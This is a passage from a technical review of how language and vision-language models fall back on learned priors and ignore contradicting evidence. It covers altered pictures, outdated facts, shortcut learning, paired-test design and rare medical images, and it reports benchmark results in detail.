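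A model that notices a conflict may still not resolve it correctly. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) report that smaller models rarely detect that a document contradicts their memory, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their own judgement about whether the fact can change. *STALE* (2026) describes a similar failure in assistants that store facts about their users. In its 400 scenarios, later information implied that a stored fact was out of date, and models that recognised this did not always apply the update. They did especially badly when the user's question assumed the old fact was still true.

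Phukan and colleagues expect that instructing search agents to check everything would help, but they did not test this. Their shared tool already came with an instruction to search whenever a fact might have changed since training, and the models still missed many deaths. A model that suggests inviting a speaker assumes, without stating it, that the speaker is alive, so it has to notice the assumption before it can check it. It then has to repeat the check for every replacement it considers, which makes thorough checking slow and expensive.

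## Whether the failures carry over between data types and tasks

When a model gives the usual answer about a five-legged dog, an altered riddle and an outdated fact, the three errors may have the same cause or different ones. If the cause is the same, a remedy that works for text might also help with pictures, and poor results on pictures might predict errors with documents. The question of whether failures carry over has three parts: whether the same kind of error appears in other types of data, whether the same models are prone to it across data types and tasks, and whether the errors share a cause or a remedy.

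### Videos, illusions, code and games

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, tested whether VLMs can measure moving objects in short videos. The model receives one real measurement as text, such as the length of a car, and has to work out another, such as the car's width or speed. The video supplies the proportions. If a car 5.67 metres long is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide on screen, then:

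width = 58/135 × 5.67 m ≈ 2.44 m

For 161 questions, the team multiplied the stated measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700 and left the video unchanged. A model that does the calculation should multiply its answer by the same factor. On a scale from 0 to 100, with partial credit for close answers, GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 15.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.9 to 29.9 and Grok 4.1's from 47.5 to 31.6. An answer that ignored the change would earn almost nothing. As a rough estimate, then, GPT-5.1 used the altered number about a quarter of the time and Grok 4.1 about two thirds. (The paper's text puts the drop at 80% for most models, but no drop in its results table exceeds 75%.)

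Here the models ignored a number in the prompt rather than something in the video. This is partly understandable, since a car length of 5,670 metres looks like a typing error. But the models also made little use of the videos. When the team removed the video and kept the text, GPT-5.1 still scored 39.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.1. The older GPT-5 scored higher without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2).

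In one of the team's examples, a video shows a simulated basketball accelerating at close to 1 metre per second squared, which contradicts the prior of 9.8 from normal gravity. When asked for the acceleration, GPT-5.1 answered 9.8, and its written reasoning contained no measurements. The researchers selected this single reply as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

Models can also report a trick where there is none, as they did with the altered riddles. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested VLMs on pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as circles that really do differ in size. Many of the models still reported an illusion. Those models are old now, but the models tested in VLMBias a year later also did badly on altered illusions.

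*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example from program code. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions, so that `print` measures the length of a text and `len` prints it. When language models had to continue a program after such a swap, they tended to use the names in their normal sense. Some larger models were more confident in the wrong continuation than smaller ones.

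Agents that learn to play games fail in a related way. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end.

The same kind of wrong answer appears in every type of data, but it does not always come from the same failure. The code models had learned what the two functions normally do, and that knowledge outweighed the line that swapped them, a failure called prior override. The CoinRun agents had no such knowledge. Running to the right earned the reward in every training level, so they did not need to learn what the coin was for. Their failure is more like that of the network that distinguished stars from moons by position.

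### Comparing the same models across tests

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 on the altered pictures in CDH-Bench (81.7% against 58.9% with multiple choice), the altered riddles (86.0% against 43.3%) and the unstated constraints in CORE-100 (a balanced accuracy of 0.913 against 0.805). These results suggest a general difference between the two models, although GPT-5.4 was right more often when they worked as search agents on the indirect questions about people who had died (92.0% against 87.5%). Success on those questions depended mainly on whether the model ran a search at all, which may be a separate behavior.

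Claude Opus 4.6 fits the idea of a general trait less well. It never missed a real constraint in CORE-100, but it solved only 34.6% of the altered riddles and had the largest drop of the nine models in that study. A tendency to look for a catch could explain both results. It would help a model account for the car having to be at the car wash, but cause errors when a riddle has no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 also applied 18% of the absent constraints in CORE-100, as this explanation predicts, but most of the other models applied more.

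CDH-Bench and CORE-100 have three models in common and rank them in the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first, Kimi K2.5 second and GPT-5.4 last. Three models are too few to settle whether the failures carry over, because two unrelated tests would give the same order one time in six. The studies also used different reasoning settings, and a more capable model may simply do better on everything.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, by Ling and colleagues, allows a larger comparison. It reports scores for nine open models on CDH-Bench, on the reversed actions of CAIT, and on VLind-Bench, an older set of pictures that contradict common knowledge. The scores on CAIT and VLind-Bench have a correlation of 0.93 (the maximum is 1), so models that did badly on one tended to do badly on the other.

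The agreement within CDH-Bench is much weaker, even though its yes/no and multiple-choice questions are about the same pictures. The correlation between the two formats is 0.76, but it drops to about 0.1 without LLaVA-NeXT, which had the lowest score on every test. Among the other eight models, scores in one format barely predict scores in the other. A ranking of models may therefore reflect the question format as much as any general tendency to rely on priors. All three tests use pictures, so they don't show whether the models that fail on pictures are also the ones that fail on riddles or documents.

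### The same fact as a picture and as a sentence

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares data types directly by presenting the same odd fact as a picture and as a sentence. Its dataset, WhatIfVis, contains 3,049 altered pictures, each paired with a sentence that states what the picture shows. For example, one picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The prompt tells the model either to consider only the picture (or sentence) or to ignore it, and then asks what surrounds the tower. The team compared the probabilities that six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, gave to the two possible answers.

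When told to use the evidence, the models favoured the right answer 73.9% of the time if the evidence was a sentence but only 45.7% if it was a picture. When told to ignore the evidence, they did about equally well with both (69.5% and 68.9%). The gap therefore comes from difficulty using the picture, not from a general failure to follow instructions.

The comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer while the model has to work it out from the picture. The researchers therefore treat the text score as an upper limit. The gap was also largest where the picture required the most work. The researchers counted an item as correct only if the model obeyed both instructions, which random choices would achieve 25% of the time. On colours, the models scored 32.8% with pictures and 49.1% with sentences, but on counts they scored 2.8% with pictures and 60.4% with sentences.

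The models usually still held the evidence when they answered wrongly. The researchers trained an image generator to redraw a picture using only the numbers from a VLM's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary pictures, so nothing in its training would lead it to add legs. They then used it on the altered animals from VLMBias, which the three VLMs in this experiment almost always got wrong. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93 to 98% of them.

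This is better evidence than the classifier's detection of a fifth leg, because the classifier had been trained to make that distinction. But a generator can redraw five legs without counting them, so the VLMs may still have been unable to count.

#### Training on one kind of question

The team next trained the six models to obey both instructions, using 1,136 examples from a single category, which covered places, times and other typical circumstances, such as what surrounds a landmark. The average score across all five categories rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. Much of the training carried over to colour, where scores approached 80%, although none of the examples were about colour.

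The remedy carried over much less to counts and weights. The weight pictures show a balance scale on which, for example, a pencil outweighs a basketball, so the model has to infer the answer from the position of the scale. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made both categories harder. A remedy can evidently carry over from one kind of question to another when the answer is visible at a glance, but it does less when the model also has to count or infer something.

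### Training on text and testing on pictures

In August 2026, Ling and colleagues tested whether training on text alone can reduce errors on pictures. They trained only the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, and left the image encoder unchanged.

The researchers started from common facts, mostly taken from public databases, such as that strawberries are red. They tested how strong the VLM's expectation was by asking it about each fact 30 times without a picture. If at least 24 answers agreed with the fact, another language model proposed different values, such as blue. The researchers kept a value only if it had appeared in at most 6 of the 30 answers. The second model then wrote a 60 to 100 word description of a scene with the new value, such as one containing a blue strawberry, and questions about the scene. This description replaced the picture in training.

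The team used only questions that the VLM had first got wrong. If a later attempt was right, the team used it as an example to imitate and also paired it with a wrong attempt to teach the VLM to prefer the right one. If every attempt failed, a much larger model supplied the reasoning. This produced 4,864 examples to imitate and 2,966 pairs, all of them text.

| Pictures | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
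|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, altered, multiple choice | 54.7% | 67.3% |
| CDH-Bench, altered, yes/no | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| CAIT | 70.5% | 87.5% |
| VLind-Bench, altered | 75.7% | 86.1% |
| CDH-Bench, normal | 94.2% | 94.0% |

Average accuracy on the altered pictures, counting CDH-Bench once, rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of usual answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. The trained model also scored higher than Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times its size and averaged 71.3%.

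All the training examples described odd scenes, so the model could have learned to pick whichever answer was less normal. The results on normal pictures count against this, because such a habit would have lowered them, and they hardly changed. CAIT has no normal pictures, so its 17-point gain is less certain. (Results on CAIT also depend heavily on the set-up, since the same model scored far lower in the original study when it answered without reasoning.)

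A more serious concern is that the training resembled the tests. The researchers drew up 28 categories of odd facts that correspond to the three benchmarks. One category is prey overpowering its predator, and CAIT includes a rabbit dragging a tiger. They removed objects and animals that appear in the tests, but the model still practised on the same kinds of contradiction and similar question formats. The paper also reports no comparison with a model trained on descriptions of ordinary scenes. Such a comparison would show how much of the gain comes from practice at reasoning about any scene, odd or not.

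#### What repeated attempts reveal

Ling and colleagues expected the transfer to work because they believe the VLM already detects the odd detail and then overrides it. Part of their evidence is that when the model tries a question eight times, at least one answer is often correct, though guessing would also produce many of these successes.

Some errors also persist across repeated attempts. In a single attempt, the three models in this experiment gave the usual answer to roughly 40% of the altered pictures. The share that got the usual answer in all eight attempts was 14 to 18 points lower, so the models gave the same wrong answer eight times in a row on about a fifth or more of the pictures.

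The team also looked at 132 errors that Qwen3-VL-8B made on CDH-Bench before training. In 109 of them, the model had chosen the usual answer. When asked to describe the relevant detail before answering, the model corrected 35 of the 132. In those 35, it probably had the evidence and neglected it. In the other 97, it may have failed to see the detail, or its expectation may have distorted the description too, as when it described a floating chair as standing on a rug.

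### Whether pictures and words match inside a model

Training on text can change answers about pictures because the same language model processes both. How much this remedy helps with pictures may depend on how closely the model's representations of the two match. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models that are good enough will develop equivalent representations whatever type of data they learn from. If so, failures to connect pictures with words should disappear as models grow.

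Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that they won't, because pictures and words contain different information. The word "green" doesn't specify a shade, and a photograph of a city may not show which country it is in. They prove that a linear formula can translate picture representations v into word representations w only if every weighted sum that cancels out for pictures also does so for words:

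if a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0, then a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = 0

For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" for pictures, the same must be true for words. The researchers tested this with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and collected photographs for each concept. They used the representations of "king", "man" and "woman" to calculate the fourth, then checked whether "queen" was among the ten closest matches. The text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the image models less than 45%.

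This is good evidence that the representations differ, but it doesn't prove that no translation works, because the theorem is about exact sums and real analogies hold only approximately. Many of the concepts, such as countries, are also hard to photograph, so their absence from pictures has little bearing on whether a model can use a fifth leg that is plainly visible.

#### Withholding a concept

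In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues connected an image classifier that recognises zebras to a language model that can describe them. They then trained the combination on pictures with text, leaving out every example involving zebras or certain other familiar things. A large version, based on LLaVA-1.5, named the withheld things in 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% when the training included them. It described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Two small versions named the withheld things in 1.2% and 3.8% of pictures.

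Both halves of these models contained the relevant knowledge, but the models could not connect it. This failure differs from prior override, although the wrong answers may look the same, because a model that cannot translate its visual input will also tend to name something familiar.

To see whether poor matching also contributes to known failures, the researchers trained 37 VLMs that differed only in their image encoders. Models whose image representations more closely matched the language model's did better on four tests of common VLM failures, including VLMBias. On two tests of visual and spatial reasoning, the correlation between match and performance was close to zero, so the better-matched encoders were not better at everything. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that improving the match would reduce the failures.

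*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, makes much the same argument and adds that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt reduce existing failures. Other experiments contradict that as a general claim. In the study by Wang and colleagues, worked examples made Qwen3-VL 235B much more accurate on altered images, and on CDH-Bench, the Qwen3-VL models that reason before answering did better than those that don't.

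The match between image models and language models also seems to be partial and still improving. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that more capable language models match image models more closely, as long as the captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. They still match much less closely than two models of the same data type do.

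A partial match is enough to explain why training on text helped. Qwen3-VL-8B had already learned from captioned pictures what strawberries and the colour blue look like, so the text only had to teach it to accept the combination. Text alone could not have taught the LLaVA model to name a zebra, because its language model already knew what a zebra was. Counting may fall between these two cases. Ling and colleagues included unusual numbers of legs and other parts in their training text, but they did not test the trained model on VLMBias or CounterCount, where the usual count is hardest to overcome.

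## How to build a test that detects ignored evidence

A weak test can make a remedy look better than it is, as CAIT, which has no normal pictures, may have done for training on text. To detect ignored evidence, researchers need a test that a model can pass only by using the evidence. The better tests combine most of these steps:

1. Choose a strong expectation with one usual answer, such as that the Statue of Liberty holds a torch.
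2. Confirm that the model has this expectation, as Lietzow and colleagues did for the colours of objects. If it doesn't know about the torch, that knowledge can't have caused its error.
3. Change one fact so that the correct answer changes, for example by putting a sword in the statue's hand.
4. Keep everything else the same, so that no other difference can explain a change in the model's answers.
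5. Have people check the finished items, and drop those on which they disagree.
6. Ask a neutral question, such as "What is the statue holding?", which mentions neither the torch nor the sword.
7. Sort the wrong answers. "A torch" suggests prior override, while "an umbrella" suggests that the model misread the picture.

### HANS, contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists have long compared examples that differ in only one respect. A minimal pair, for instance, is two words that differ by a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". Between 2019 and 2020, three groups used related methods to find shortcuts in language models.

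In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence contained only words from the first. In MNLI, the usual training set, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could get them right with another shortcut.

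HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The suspected shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. This shortcut and two narrower versions of it give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, the shortcut wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

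All four models tested on HANS had done well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone can't explain the models' errors.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from existing tests by hand in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one item, a model sees two photographs and has to judge the statement that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one of them. The statement is true, but changing "two" to "three", changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or replacing one of the photographs makes it false. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

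The model LXMERT answered 76.4% of the original items from this test correctly and 61.1% of the edited ones. It got every version right in 30.1% of the contrast sets. On film reviews, another model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, while people scored 94.3% and 93.9%.

Most edits took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because that would tailor the items to that model's weaknesses. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model hasn't learned the intended rule, but not that the model has learned it, since it might fail on edits nobody tried.

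*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts methods from software testing into a procedure called CheckList, which includes simple items that each target one ability. One item, for systems that classify text as positive or negative, is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial systems from Microsoft and Amazon failed on every sentence of this type, and Google's failed on 90.4%.

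CheckList also includes edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. Google's system failed 20.8% of these tests. Such edits are useful in paired tests because a model that changes its answer after any edit could otherwise appear to be using the evidence.

### Why both answers in a pair must be right

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with a normal item and an altered one. Every question has the same two possible answers, a usual one that is right for the normal item and an unusual one that is right for the altered item. The table shows how four imaginary models would score.

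| How the model answers | Normal items right | Altered items right | Average accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the usual answer | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always gives the unusual answer | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | about 50 | about 50 | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the evidence | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

None of the first three models uses the evidence, and all three have the same average accuracy and zero selectivity, the measure used for the car wash pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right separates guessing, which succeeds on ½ × ½ = ¼ of the pairs, from always giving the same answer, which succeeds on none. To tell which answer a model favours, a tester also needs its accuracy on the normal and altered items separately.

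Many studies report only the two accuracies, but these still limit how many pairs a model can have got right. If n is the accuracy on normal items and a the accuracy on altered ones, then:

n + a − 1 ≤ share of pairs with both right ≤ the smaller of n and a

In CounterCount's main test, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on one picture in each pair and 49.5% on the other. On average, they therefore got both pictures right in 41.1 to 49.5% of pairs.

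*NaturalBench* (2024), the set of paired photographs with opposite answers, shows how much difference it makes to require correct answers for both photographs. BLIP-2, an older VLM, gave the right answer 56.2% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But it was right about both photographs for only 14.0% of the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The reason is that BLIP-2 usually gave the same answer for both photographs. When the correct answers are opposite, repeating an answer makes exactly one of the two right. If every reply is one of the two possible answers, then:

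share of questions with a repeated answer = 2 × (accuracy − share with both right)

For BLIP-2 this gives 2 × (56.2% − 14.0%) = 84.4%. o3, a much newer model, was right 86.1% of the time and right about both photographs for 73.4% of the questions, so it still repeated its answer for about a quarter of the questions. BLIP-2's result may be unusually poor because the researchers used it to help find confusing photographs, the kind of bias that Gardner and colleagues warn about.

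Many of the repeated answers came from a bias towards "yes", or towards option B in multiple-choice questions. To remove this bias, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the answers for each photograph, and assigned "yes" to the photograph for which the model favoured it more. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right for both photographs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Some of this gain is automatic, since guessing now succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. But 94% is far above half, so GPT-4o often favoured "yes" more strongly for the correct photograph even when it answered "yes" to both.

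### Ruling out other causes in stages

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives each model three easier tests first, to separate prior override from other causes of error. In every test, the model judges one true and one false statement and passes only if it gets both right. The table shows the four tests for a generated picture of the Statue of Liberty with a sword.

| What is tested | What the model receives | True statement | False statement |
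|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Normal picture | The statue holds a torch | The statue holds a sword |
| Perception | Altered picture | The Statue of Liberty is there | An umbrella is there |
| Willingness to contradict common sense | Altered picture and a text that mentions the sword | The statue holds a sword | The statue holds a torch |
| Reliance on the prior | Altered picture | The statue holds a sword | The statue holds a torch |

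The final score covers only the items for which the model passed the first three tests, which can change how models compare. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B, two older open models, each passed the last test on about 21% of all items. On the items that counted towards the final score, LLaVA passed 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. Based on the final scores, InstructBLIP seems to have relied more heavily on its prior, a difference that was not visible in the scores on all items.

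A smaller LLaVA model passed none of the knowledge tests, as would happen if it gave the same verdict on both statements every time. Without the earlier tests, its 0% score on the last test could have looked like total reliance on priors.

The stages don't rule out every other cause of failure. The perception test checks whether the model can recognise the statue, but not whether it can see the sword, so a model could pass it and still fail the last test because it can't make out what the statue is holding. The last prompt also includes an instruction to forget common sense, so the test may understate how often a model relies on its prior when the question is neutral. Each model's final score covers different items, so comparisons between models are only approximate.

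### Unclear pictures, leading questions and hard counts

Image generators often fail to produce the oddity that researchers ask for. Lee and colleagues generated 5,052 altered pictures, and three reviewers voted on whether each was clear and free of visual flaws. Only 2,274 (45%) remained. Lin and colleagues had five people check their generated scenes and remove questions that reasoning alone could answer. CounterCount adds a further check by having other people take the finished test.

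Wording can cause errors too. The yes/no question about the six-fingered hand in *CDH-Bench* joins the usual and unusual numbers of fingers with "and not". In one published reply about the normal hands, the model counted five fingers on each, then repeated the question several times while trying to interpret it. An error after such reasoning might come from the question's grammar rather than a prior. Sun and colleagues use yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions about altered pictures, which helps reveal errors that depend on the format.

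A change can also be hard to see. Vo and colleagues found that models did slightly worse on three-legged birds than on five-legged mammals, although three is easier to count than five. They suggest that birds' thin legs are harder to detect. A tester can check for such problems with similarly difficult items that trigger no expectation, as Vo and colleagues did with plain rectangles.

Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite problem, because a model may succeed without looking at the picture. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models on many benchmarks without the images, to find and remove questions the models could still answer. It notes that the answers in CountBench are mostly small numbers, so leading models' high scores on it are weaker evidence of counting than they seem. But removing questions that can be answered without the image would be a mistake in the normal half of a paired test, because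 those questions are supposed to be answerable from the prior.

### What happens when a test becomes well known

Once a test is public, developers can train on its items or on similar ones. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and most of the models then did very well on HANS.

To see what the models had learned, the team left some sentence types out of the added examples. BERT, the strongest of the four models, then scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence implies the second. The added examples still included many pairs in which a passive first sentence doesn't imply the second, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" to any passive sentence. But training on the full set of added examples also improved BERT's results on a separate test with different words and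 sentence types, especially on short sentences, so some of what it learned was more general.

A test can also contain a shortcut. Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, so a model could score 100% on those animals by adding one to the usual number. *SABRE Prior*, another set of altered animals, avoids this by varying the change. Its examples include a boar with five legs, a deer with six and an elephant with seven.

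Researchers can delay these problems by keeping some items private or regularly making new ones. The NaturalBench team designed its procedure to work with new collections of photographs and has used it on two more, including one with captions in Chinese and Hindi. New items can also reveal likely contamination, as an unpublished version of the question about Alice's siblings did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

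### When new data contains the old shortcuts

Instead of building pairs, researchers often test a model on another dataset for the same task, assuming that a shortcut from the training data will fail there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP) checked this assumption for models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a passage.

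The team compared models trained on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They looked at five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's own test questions into those it could solve and those it could not. They measured how much a model relied on the shortcut by how far its accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

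The team then ranked the models by this reliance and by their accuracy on five other datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

The ranking of models by accuracy on the ordinary SQuAD test had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by reliance on shortcuts, so the two rankings agreed on 85% of model pairs. For accuracy on the NaturalQuestions dataset, τ was only 0.09, or agreement on about 55% of pairs, and for SearchQA it was 0.25. The most accurate model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could rely 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary SQuAD test, because the team measured reliance on shortcuts with the same SQuAD questions.

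One possible reason is that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts. To test this, Štefánik and colleagues trained one type of model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, but 15.3% after training on TriviaQA and 16.2% on SearchQA. A model that uses these shortcuts may therefore keep its high score on the new data.

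But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Training on TriviaQA strongly encouraged them, yet accuracy on TriviaQA matched the ranking by shortcuts more closely than accuracy on any other dataset did. The study covers only one task and a few known shortcuts, but it is good evidence that a shortcut can still work when the dataset changes. Similarly, some shortcuts in chest X-rays work at every hospital.

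### Rare cases that occur naturally

Researchers test models on generated pictures, such as a five-legged dog, because they are easier to control than natural photographs, even though few users will ever photograph such a dog. Alzahrani and colleagues note that it is extremely difficult to find natural photographs that differ only in the number of parts. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, the paper that introduced ViLP, adds that pictures from the internet tend to fit the priors that models learned from similar pictures. But generated pictures may look unnatural in other ways, and a model might fail for that reason.

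In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested models on real medical images instead. They collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, two kidneys fused into one, or a heart that points to the right. For comparison, they asked the same questions about 100 images of typical anatomy. They removed any markings that would reveal the answer.

The 25 VLMs averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5 did best on the rare images, but its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, and it gave the usual answer for 49.1% of them. When the kidneys were fused, the models answered 96% of the time that there were two kidneys. Three medical students scored 91.2% on the typical images and 83.0% on the rare ones.

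This is strong evidence that the failures on altered pictures are not just caused by image generators. But the comparison is less exact than with edited pictures, because the two images in a pair come from different patients and may differ in many ways. The students' lower score suggests the rare images were slightly harder, but not by enough to explain the models' much larger drop. All the images were publicly available, so the models may have seen some in training, which would probably inflate their scores.

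An ordinary test would hardly register this failure. Fused kidneys of the most common type occur in about 1 in 500 people. If GPT-5 had the accuracies above and 1 patient in 500 had rare anatomy, its overall accuracy would be:

0.998 × 79.9% + 0.002 × 43.9% ≈ 79.8%

That is only about 0.1 percentage points lower than its accuracy on typical patients.

Mayer and colleagues also asked models whether anything in an image was atypical. The models' answer was yes for most of the images, both rare and typical. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at this task, mentioned the actual oddity in only 34.1% of the rare images that it called atypical.

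In a follow-up, the team asked three models to make clinical decisions that depended on the anatomy in the image. The models now did much better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. Their written reasoning suggested that they tended to choose the more cautious treatment, which was right for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones. Overall, they did about as well as a rule that ignores the image. If the test had included only the rare cases, the models would have appeared to recognise unusual anatomy well. The team considers these results preliminary because the test was small and sensitive to wording.
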